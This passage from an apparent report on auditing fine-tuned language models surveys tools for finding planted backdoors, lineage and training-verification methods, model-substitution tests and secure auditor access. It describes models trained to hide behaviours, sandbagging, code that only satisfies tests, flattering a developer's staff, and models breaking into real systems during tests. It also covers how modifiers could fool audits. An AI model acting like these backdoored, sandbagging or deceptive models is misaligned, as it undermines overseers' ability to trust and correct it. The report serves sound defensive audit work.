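The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. The helper model generated many varied prompts for these techniques and returned all the results at once.

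These techniques need more control than a normal chat window provides. An auditor who can't get the weights should at least ask for an interface that accepts raw text, user turns and prefilled answers. User sampling, in which the model writes user messages, could be particularly useful for the support firm's model. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped expose it. When the agent used user sampling, the model produced messages from fictional Anthropic employees, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. A model with a planted order number might similarly write customer messages that contain the number.

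White-box tools helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, five such tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On models trained on conversations, with the same training against confession, the difference was less than one point. With the stronger training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. Over all 56 models, white-box tools and plain chat had about the same success rate.

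The support firm trains on conversations, so its case is closer to the half of the benchmark's models that were trained the same way. Those models were much harder to audit. Text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80% of the document-trained models, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor of such a model would need something the agents lacked, and the obvious candidates are the training data and the original model.

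### Why useful evidence can go to waste

Some tools produced good clues that didn't lead the agent to the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use the tools, or used them badly. Agents with plain text completion did not try it in two-thirds of runs. Others used prefilling to start the model's response with words it would probably have written anyway.

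Other agents spent their time investigating false leads, because honesty steering made models confess to bad behaviours they didn't have. Agents given Petri's transcripts tested the model themselves about a third as often as agents given plain chat.

An auditor can get a relevant clue from a model's internals and still not identify the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder worked better on a model that criticized AI regulation. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 by prefilling with a helper,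 which didn't require access to the internals.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small and fairly old model, so a stronger agent might waste less, but better agents alone may not be enough. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, and tested them on behaviour that nobody had planted. The agent had to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. In one case, a model misread a short program because of misleading parameter names in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, and the same was true with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent.

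The tools' output usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. A real auditor could test for that link by changing the prompt, so this result doesn't make the tools useless. But it suggests that success at finding planted behaviour may not carry over to accidental damage, such as a support model's weakened refusals.

How a test model is trained also affects how well the tools appear to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in medical models and audited 163 of them. Steering, sparse autoencoders and a version of the J-lens all helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. The auditor did better without any white-box tool when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, so asking a model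 to think step by step is an easy first test.

### Training a model to report its own changes

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, developed a method especially well suited to modified models. They made several hundred fine-tunes of one original model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter that made any of these fine-tunes describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tune of that original and ask what is unusual about it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the task as describing the behavioural change contained in the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights.

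With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best method, but AuditBench gives 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the tool's lead may be small. They also tested their method on nine models that answered harmful requests written in code. It identified the missing refusals in 57.8% of attempts without any training data, though its output never mentioned the code. On the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of the self-reports described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag.

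That 15.8% reflects the method's main weakness, which is that the adapter often makes models report behaviours from its own training set that they don't have. This is especially common when an auditor attaches the adapter to the original model. An auditor could use the original model as a control by questioning both the original and modified models and discounting anything that both report. The remaining reports would be hypotheses to test with prompts.

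### Should the modifier supply the artifacts?

It is better for an auditor to have the access needed to make interpretability artifacts, such as a trained probe and its scores, than to receive finished ones from the modifier. A modifier can report only its most favourable probes, just as it can with test results. It could also set a probe's threshold high enough to avoid alarms, or keep training the model until a particular probe stopped reacting.

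A faulty tool can mislead an auditor even if the modifier reports everything. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts. An oracle supplied by the modifier might therefore miss the behaviour the auditor is looking for, by accident or by design.

The work and computation required are another reason not to make every modifier build these tools. A probe for a layer with 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters and is easy to train, but an introspection adapter requires hundreds of specially made models. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so applying it to all 10 million tokens of the support firm's data would generate billions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the computation by averaging activations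 over several tokens. This made invented facts easier to detect, as long as the averaged span was no longer than the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to detect.

It makes more sense to build an expensive tool once for each popular original model and share it among auditors. This has already begun. AuditBench used published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B. Natural language autoencoders and introspection adapters have also been released for open models.

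A tool built for the original model may not work as well after fine-tuning. *Telling FIBS* used an oracle trained on the original model's activations and noted that the modified models' activations were slightly different from its training data. A sparse autoencoder may also have no feature for what the modifier added. The one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that graders have known biases. They built their natural language autoencoder from the modified model, which avoids some of this problem but requires building a new one after each modification.

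An auditor can check a shared tool by fine-tuning the original model on similar data with a known, harmless quirk added. If the tool doesn't find the quirk, then its finding nothing in the modifier's model is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

The auditor also needs enough detail to repeat the modifier's analysis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10% in either direction. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test result improved early in an autoencoder's training, but some later got worse. Two honest analysts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model by choosing different questions or stopping training at different points.

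The modifier shouldn't have to create tools for the audit. But if it made any while developing the model, or cites one as evidence of safety, it should give the auditor the tool along with the report.

| Artifact | What the modifier should supply | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weights, layer, threshold, training examples, and scores from every probe it trained | Run it on new examples and on the original model |
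| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary, labels and a description of its training text | Compare how well it reconstructs the two models' activations |
| Steering | Direction, layer, strength, and all steered and unsteered answers | Steer the original in the same way and see whether it makes the same confessions |
| Activation oracle | Adapter, exact questions and all answers | Reword the questions and ask about concepts known to be present |
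| Natural language autoencoder | Both of its models, layer, length of training and all descriptions | Look for repeated themes and confirm them with prompts or training data |
| Introspection adapter | Adapter, list of behaviours used to train it and all self-reports | Discount behaviours that the original also reports |

Every check in the table requires running the modified model and either recording or changing its activations or attaching an adapter to it. A host that won't release the model's weights could let the auditor run these checks on the host's computers.

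## How can an auditor check that the documents are true?

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, an auditor doesn't know that the materials are genuine. A dishonest modifier could delete the harmful examples from a dataset before handing it over, present a model it had already altered as the original, or submit one model for the audit and serve customers another. For a fine-tune as small as the support firm's, the best check is to repeat the training. If training a genuine original with the declared data and settings produces exactly the firm's weights, the auditor can practically rule out undisclosed training data. But the firm has to prepare for this check before it trains. The other checks are slower or less certain, and none can show that a modifier has disclosed every model it made.

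### Hashes, signatures and inventories

If the firm's copy of the original model has the same hash as the developer's official release, the two files are identical. The auditor should get the release's hash from the developer, not from the firm.

An auditor may see only part of a dataset, and can't check that part against a single hash of the whole. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a hash tree instead. The firm would hash each of its 10,000 conversations, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash, the root, remained. Changing any conversation would change the root. The auditor would receive the root before training and later pick 300 conversations at random. The firm would have to produce each one with the 14 hashes that link it to the root, so it couldn't replace a harmful conversation with a harmless one after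 learning which the auditor chose.

A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a method for signing models in which the maker lists the hash of every file and signs the list. SPDX (through its AI profile) and CycloneDX are machine-readable inventory formats that were created to list software components and now have fields for a model's ancestry and training data. With complete inventories, an auditor could trace a model through all five generations of a family like Granite.

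None of this makes a statement true. The firm could remove 100 backdoored conversations, then hash and sign what remained. Timing gives some protection, since a hash that the firm lodges with the auditor before training is much harder to fake than one it produces afterwards. A minimal signed record for the support firm would contain:

| Entry | What the firm records | What the auditor does with it |
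|---|---|---|
| Original model | Name, release and hash of every file | Compares the hashes with the developer's |
| Training data | Root hash of the conversations in training order; their sources, including any model that wrote some | Checks the disclosed conversations against the root |
| Recipe | Training code, rank, α, learning rate, batch size, number of steps, random seed | Repeats the fine-tune |
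| Equipment | Type and number of chips, software versions | Repeats it under the same conditions |
| Results | Hashes of the adapter, merged model and checkpoints | Confirms which files the tests used |
| Deployment | Hash of the file on the server, system prompt, compression and sampling settings | Compares the served model with the audited one |
| Other runs | Every other fine-tune in the project, including abandoned ones | Asks for any that look relevant |
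| Signature | Responsible person, date and signature over all entries | Establishes who vouched for the record, and when |

The firm should lodge the first four entries before it starts training.

### Does the model descend from the declared original?

The support firm names the model it modified, but many modifiers don't. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a model and its parent remain far more alike than two models trained separately. The paper's tool compares small samples of weights from the same positions in two models. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, which takes about two minutes.

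The tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the auditor supplies a list of possible parents, the tool can also estimate each one's share of a merged model. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published figures.

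*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives the auditor a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity if the two models had been trained independently. The test compares the real pair with altered copies that would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. If the real pair is more similar than all 999 copies, for example, the p-value is 0.001. The test still works after long fine-tuning. A second version doesn't give exact p-values but withstands deliberate disguise, such as rearranging a model's internal parts. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is weaker against disguise.

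An organization might also falsely claim that its model was derived from a reputable parent model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) presents a method for testing such claims. On the Llama 3 family, the method would rank a true claim above a false one 97.7% of the time.

An auditor without the suspect model's weights has to judge its origin from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often the suspect agrees with the supposed parent and compares that with the rate for unrelated models, because any two models sometimes agree by chance. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, make chance agreement less likely by choosing 40 multiple-choice questions on which the parent consistently gives an unusual wrong answer. Across 770 pairs of models, this method detected 87.8% of related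 pairs at a 1% false positive rate, while four older methods detected 7% to 19%. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When every model received plain text without a chat format, the best older method reached 81.6%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on models whose modifiers had trained them to answer such questions differently.

These tests identify a family more reliably than an exact file. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may declare a tie between two releases of the same model, so it might not distinguish the March release from the May one. These tests also can't show whether someone tampered with the parent first. If the support firm planted a backdoor, called the result its "original" and then fine-tuned it honestly, every lineage test would confirm the declared family. Comparing the original's hash with the developer's would expose the tampering. Lineage tests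 are therefore most useful when a modifier names no original or somebody disputes the one it names.

### Rerunning the fine-tune

One chip could repeat the support firm's training in about 53 minutes, according to the estimate based on the European Commission's formula. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 examples in 62.8 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 examples would take about five minutes, though the firm's examples may be longer and its hardware slower. If a suitable chip rents for $3 an hour, the computing would cost less than $3 by either estimate, far less than the auditor's time.

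An auditor who repeats the training often gets slightly different weights even when the documents are true, because computers round after every addition and the order of additions affects the result. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and different chips split them differently, so tiny differences accumulate over hundreds of training steps.

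*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers can generally make training repeatable on one platform and software release by fixing the random seeds and choosing deterministic settings. Results may differ on another type of chip or software version, so the signed record should include the chip type and software version used. An auditor without the same chip may eventually be able to simulate it. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a program that exactly reproduced the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. To use this method, the auditor must know which chip the modifier used. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training, but a full rerun would have to reproduce the other operations too.

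Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the problem by fixing the order of every operation in advance. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch, and anyone can replay any single step on ordinary hardware, even an Apple laptop, and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Training took about five times as long as with standard software. That slowdown is expensive for a month of training on 48 chips, but the support firm's run would still take only four or five hours.

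If the firm made no such preparations, the auditor can repeat the fine-tune several times, see how much the results differ, and check whether the firm's weights fall within that range. This would probably expose a firm that had hidden half its data, but it might miss 100 hidden conversations out of 10,000. Diffing the firm's model against the reruns might still reveal them, for example if a word like "address" came near the top of the list.

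An exact match is much stronger evidence, because extra training data would have changed the weights. But it depends on the starting point being genuine. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train first on private data and then on the declared set. The auditor rules this out by starting from the developer's own release. An exact match also doesn't show that the declared data is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

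### Evidence recorded during training

Repeating a large fine-tune in full may be too expensive. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proofs of training data, which are procedures that let a trainer convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. One method relies on the tendency of a model to predict an example unusually well just after training on it. A verifier with the checkpoints can look for this temporary improvement on the declared examples. In the paper's tests, the procedures caught a wide variety of attacks.

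A model can show the expected improvement on every declared example and still have trained on undeclared ones. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the 2023 method could not reliably detect this added data, which is what an auditor looking for a backdoor most needs to find.

Liu and Sharma's own system logs every training step, including hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. If the trainer runs an unlogged step, the fingerprint at the end of one logged step won't match the one at the start of the next. The system also repeats about 1% of steps, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. It almost always detected when data had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that known poisoning attacks require. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer.

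The program that writes the log is the weak point because it runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it. They tested it on training from scratch, not on adapters.

Jin and colleagues rely on hardware instead. Some processors contain a secure enclave, a sealed area that can sign a statement identifying the program that ran inside it. Training entirely inside an enclave is impractical because a small image model took 31 times as long and large language models don't fit. The host therefore trains normally and divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. It sends the auditor hashes of the intermediate results at the edges of each block. The auditor then picks blocks for an enclave to recalculate, without seeing the weights.

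This method made training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model 18% to 36% slower. For a run as long as the support firm's, the host would have to store roughly 0.6 to 1 terabyte of intermediate results. If a dishonest host tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random catches it about 65% of the time. If it tampers with only one, the chance is 1%. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest that an auditor worried about planted data check the first layers, where the training examples enter the model, at every step. The method suits customers of a fine-tuning API, who otherwise have to trust the host.

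### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that an organization carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. Its security comes from mathematics, so the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) put the proving time for Liao and colleagues' system at two to four minutes per training step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the support firm's 53-minute run would take about five weeks on one chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens for a system that ties each proof to a hash of the dataset. Proving the roughly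 4,900 steps in the firm's 10 million tokens would then take 23 to 42 hours on a machine with several chips. Such a proof shows that the firm used the dataset it committed to, but if the dataset stays secret, the auditor still doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor.

Proving a test result takes much less work than proving a training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the modifier commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the modifier proves the score. The modifier can't train for the test because its weights are already fixed, and it can't report only its best run because the auditor chooses the questions. Proving the main operations for one 512-token text took 131 seconds on a 13-billion-parameter model. An auditor could use this scheme to measure how a closed model responds to harmful requests without receiving the weights, although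 the proof covers a slightly rounded copy of them.

The support firm doesn't need any of this, because it can give the auditor its data and weights under a contract, and an ordinary rerun costs less.

### Is the audited model the one customers use?

After a clean audit, the firm could still serve a different model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this that needs only the text an API returns. The auditor runs the audited model privately and calculates how surprising each reply is to it:

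z = (surprise of the reply − surprise expected from the model) / standard deviation

The auditor first adjusts for how randomly the provider samples words, then counts the replies with z above 3. Too many such replies suggest that another model wrote some of them. A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest services for two open models, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. They also simulated providers that secretly answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. In 13 of 16 set-ups, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. But it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform with replies of ordinary length, even if that release answered a quarter of the requests.

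That failure matters for modified models because a clean and a backdoored fine-tune of the same original may be even more alike than two successive releases, so the test would probably miss a switch between them. Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice method wouldn't distinguish them either, because it treats every fine-tune of one original as related. System prompts can also cause false alarms. One service that adds its own system prompt triggered an alarm in 79% to 99% of tests, so the auditor needs the support firm's system prompt before starting.

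More access allows a more reliable check. If the live service returns scores for the whole vocabulary, the auditor can compare them with scores from the audited copy. Scores from identical weights should differ only by rounding, while scores from two different fine-tunes would usually differ by more. The firm could still recognize the auditor's requests and send them to the audited model. An unannounced visit to hash the weights file on the server is harder to evade, though it covers only that server on that day.

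*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes secure enclaves as a possible way to prove which model a provider runs, though with some loss of speed and only if providers adopt them. Zero-knowledge proofs of individual answers are also becoming faster. Xia and colleagues list a system from the vendor Attestable that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a customer chat.

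### What if something was left out?

All these methods test only material the auditor knows about. Suppose the support firm fine-tunes one adapter honestly and keeps a second for a few customers. The first passes every check, including the hashes and the rerun, but the auditor never learns that the second exists. Cloud bills might reveal it, but a 53-minute run is easy to miss in a monthly total. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects auditors to rule out material deception by a company only at the paper's highest assurance level.

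An organization can still omit a training run from the list of other runs in the signed record, but the named person who signed it will then have made a false statement, which a customer or regulator can act on. The auditor should also ask engineers separately what they trained and compare their answers with the list.

### When the modifier refuses access

Lawyers use the term adverse inference when a court assumes that evidence somebody withheld would have counted against them. Financial auditors follow a milder rule. They don't assume that missing records are damaging, but they don't give a clean opinion without enough evidence. International Standard on Auditing 705 and its American counterpart, AS 3105 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, provide for three kinds of departure from a clean opinion:

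| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Possible equivalent for the support firm |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | A material error or gap has limited effects | The firm withholds the transcripts of one safety test |
| Adverse | The evidence shows errors that are material and pervasive | The firm says its model is safe, but it leaks customers' records throughout the auditor's tests |
| Disclaimer (no opinion) | A gap could have effects that are material and pervasive | The firm withholds its training data and weights |

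Under ISA 705, when management restricts an audit, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor informs the people who oversee the company and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows and otherwise disclaims an opinion. AS 3105 says that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when restrictions imposed by the client significantly limit the audit.

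Under these rules, a few missing training examples may count as pervasive because they can affect the whole model, whereas a missing invoice usually affects one line of the accounts. For example, 100 conversations out of 10,000 may be enough to create a backdoor. If the support firm withholds even 5% of its data, the auditor should give no opinion on whether the model contains a backdoor, unless an exact rerun inside an enclave fills the gap. The auditor could still give a clean opinion on how often the model refuses harmful requests, because that conclusion comes from direct tests. Giving a separate opinion on each claim would therefore make sense.

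A modifier may also lack something the auditor needs, such as the original model's training data. ISA 705 applies whether the modifier lacks the evidence or refuses to provide it, because the opinion depends on the evidence the auditor obtained. The auditor of the support firm could limit the engagement to the fine-tune and state in the report that nobody examined how the original model was trained. The auditor must give the reason for a modified opinion in the report, so customers can see whether the firm lacked the material or refused to hand it over.

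## How can confidential material be shown to an auditor?

The support firm can send an auditor its adapter and conversations under an ordinary confidentiality contract. A company with closed weights will usually refuse to send them, but it can let the auditor run many of the same analyses on the company's computers. If a company limits what the auditor can examine, the auditor may miss a harmful modification. Limiting only what the auditor can publish still allows a sound audit, but nobody else can check it.

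### Who has something to protect?

The modifier wants to protect trade secrets, such as a carefully chosen dataset. The people who appear in the data want privacy. The support firm's customers, for example, gave their addresses only to get a parcel delivered. If the original model is closed, its developer wants to keep the weights from both the modifier and the auditor.

Leaks can also endanger the public, because an auditor may hold a model that no longer refuses harmful requests or a dataset about pathogens. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. To copy a modified open-weight model, a thief needs to steal only the adapter, because anyone can download the base model.

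The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a modifier that sees them can train its next model to pass the tests. An auditor that has the weights can keep the questions secret by running the tests on its own computers, but if the weights stay with the modifier, the modifier's computers process every question.

### How risky is each kind of access?

Hurel and colleagues rated these risks for RUSI in May 2026, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They define seven categories of security risk and add weaponisation as a possible outcome. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly.

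The table shows ratings for five of the matrix's eight kinds of access. It omits system settings, connected tools and computing infrastructure. A dash means the matrix has no rating.

| Risk | Sending prompts | Reading weights and activations | Changing weights | Training data | Evaluation results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: copying the weights, or imitating the model from its answers | Medium | High | Medium | – | – |
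| Capability reconstruction: learning enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation: planting a backdoor or removing safeguards | – | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Safety bypass: getting around the safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Accidental exposure: leaking material by mistake | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
| Credential compromise: stealing an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
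| Access persistence: using access that should have ended | Medium | – | High | – | – |
| Weaponisation: using the model to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

Google supported the project, and the report covers only closed frontier models. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with context. The ratings would certainly change for the support firm, because its original model is already public and a thief could gain only the adapter. The 10,000 support conversations wouldn't help a competitor much either. The firm's main risk is accidental exposure of customers' data.

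The matrix gives its highest ratings to changing weights, partly because somebody with that access could tamper with the model that customers use. But an auditor who fine-tunes a model to bring out hidden abilities needs only a separate copy, which the owner can delete afterwards. The copy could still leak. However, a company that sells fine-tuning already lets paying customers change copies of its model, so it would be odd to refuse an auditor the same access.

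Hurel and colleagues use the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues match each level to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice:

| Level | Model access | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates; models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Releases with significant jumps in ability |
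| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" methods | Step changes in ability; release decisions that depend on the results |

These levels don't suit modified models well because they group materials with very different risks. Hurel and colleagues put full training data and the weights together at AL3. But a company with closed weights could reasonably show an auditor a small fine-tuning dataset while keeping the weights on its own servers. The auditor should therefore negotiate access to each kind of material separately.

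### Five ways to give an auditor access

| Arrangement | Training data | Weights | Evaluation results | Interpretability artifacts | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room at the company | Yes | Only if the room has computers to run the models | Yes | Reports | Reruns and model diffing, without those computers |
| Clean team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Checks by colleagues outside the team |
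| Remote analysis | Only if the owner adds search tools | The auditor uses them but can't copy them | New tests | Depends on the interface | Anything the interface doesn't offer; secret test questions |
| Secure enclave | Yes, for an agreed program | Yes, for an agreed program | Yes | Yes | Free exploration; training a large model entirely inside |
| Several auditors | One auditor | Another auditor | Either | Usually the auditor with the weights | Tests based on the data, unless the auditors cooperate |

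In a **reading room**, the auditor reads the material on the company's premises and takes no copies. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such rooms, with escorts and background checks. A room works well for a list of past fine-tunes but badly for a dataset. The support firm's dataset of 10 million tokens is about 7.5 million words, which would take one person 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The room therefore needs search software and preferably a language model of the auditor's choice that runs without an internet connection. The auditor also needs to be able to prompt the modified model there, to test any suspicious string immediately.

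Anthropic has gone further with the non-profit evaluator METR. Under an arrangement announced in October 2026, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

Auditors who can search a company's systems depend less on what the company selects for them. Even an honest selection can be incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing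 else as serious.

A **clean team** is a small group within the audit team that sees the most sensitive material and passes only agreed conclusions to the other auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that clean teams work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Evaluators already restrict information internally. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

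A clean team can perform any analysis, but few people can catch its mistakes. Its members also remember what they saw, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. Attackers target auditors too. METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's public infrastructure in the second. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, contracts that require the auditor to destroy data, and a check of the auditor's security before access begins.

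**Remote analysis** keeps the weights on the owner's servers while the auditor sends prompts or commands through a special interface. A good interface can let the auditor record activations, steer the model or fine-tune a copy. If the interface returns only text, the auditor cannot compare the original and modified models' weights, activations or output scores.

Output scores can reveal secrets about a closed model. The model calculates them as:

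scores = W(output) × h

The final list of activations is h. If h contains 4,096 numbers, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects more than 4,096 varied lists can count the independent patterns and so learn the model's width. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered such details from a model's output probabilities.

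Kocher and colleagues' comparison used more than enough positions to reveal the width, but it needed only the tokens whose scores had risen most at each position. The owner could do the subtraction itself and return only those tokens, which would reveal much less. The auditor would then have to trust the owner's calculation or ask for it to run in an enclave.

**Secure enclaves.** An enclave can keep the owner's weights and the auditor's questions secret from each other:

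1. Both sides read and approve a program, for example one that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.
2. The processor signs a statement that the enclave is running that program.
3. The owner sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

The non-profit OpenMined piloted enclaves for AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. In January 2026 they thought such privacy tools would probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies could rely on them at scale. Jin and colleagues' more recent system reduces the load by having an enclave recalculate only parts of a training run.

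The choice of output determines what can leak. A refusal rate takes up a few bytes and 500 written answers take up about a megabyte, while the support firm's full model takes up 16 gigabytes. A limit on output size would therefore stop a malicious program from leaking the model, but not from leaking a customer's address.

Enclaves are poorly suited to exploration because each new program needs approval. The AI auditor in Egler and colleagues' experiment chose each step after seeing the result of the last. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having AI analyse material that is too sensitive to share. An auditor like the one in the experiment could run inside the enclave and release only its report. The report would have to include the prompts that produced harmful answers, so that a person could confirm the finding by resending them.

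A company could give one auditor the data and another the weights, so that neither could rebuild the model. The risk is that the auditor with the weights would lack the data, which Egler and colleagues' experiment showed is most useful for deciding what to test. The auditor with the data should therefore write test prompts for the other. In the support firm's case, a prompt could include a suspicious order number without the conversations it appeared in.

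### Hiding personal data without hiding the backdoor

Whichever arrangement the support firm chooses, it may want to remove personal details from its conversations first. Doing this carelessly could hide a backdoor from the auditor. Suppose the backdoor's trigger is an order number that appears in 100 conversations. If the firm replaces every order number with the word "ORDER", the auditor can't see that one of them recurs.

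The firm should instead replace each number with a unique code and use that code wherever the number appears. The auditor could then notice that "ORDER-0417" appears 100 times, always before a reply that reveals an address. To test whether the number triggers that reply, the auditor would write prompts containing the code, and software at the firm would put the real number back before sending the prompts to the model.

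Masked conversations no longer match the hashes that the firm recorded before training. The firm could submit a second set of hashes for the masked versions, and the auditor could compare a random sample of the originals with their masked copies in a reading room.

Hurel and colleagues also list differential privacy among the possible protections for data. This technique adds random noise to results so that they barely depend on any one person's record. It is useful for publishing statistics but poorly suited to showing an auditor a training set, because noise that hides one customer's record can also hide a few harmful examples.

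### When another company holds the weights

Suppose the support firm had fine-tuned a closed model through an API. It could give its auditor the conversations but not the weights, which the API provider keeps. The provider has no contract with the auditor and may never have heard of the audit. Hurel and colleagues' matrix doesn't cover this situation, since they assume that an evaluator deals directly with the model's developer.

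The firm can still arrange a useful audit on its own. Egler and colleagues' auditor saw no weights and needed only the training data and the ability to prompt both the original and modified models. A customer can usually offer these for as long as the provider keeps the original available. But the customer can't offer activations, the weight difference or an exact rerun, or prove which weights the provider is using to answer its requests.

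For those, the provider has to cooperate. The firm should ask it to:

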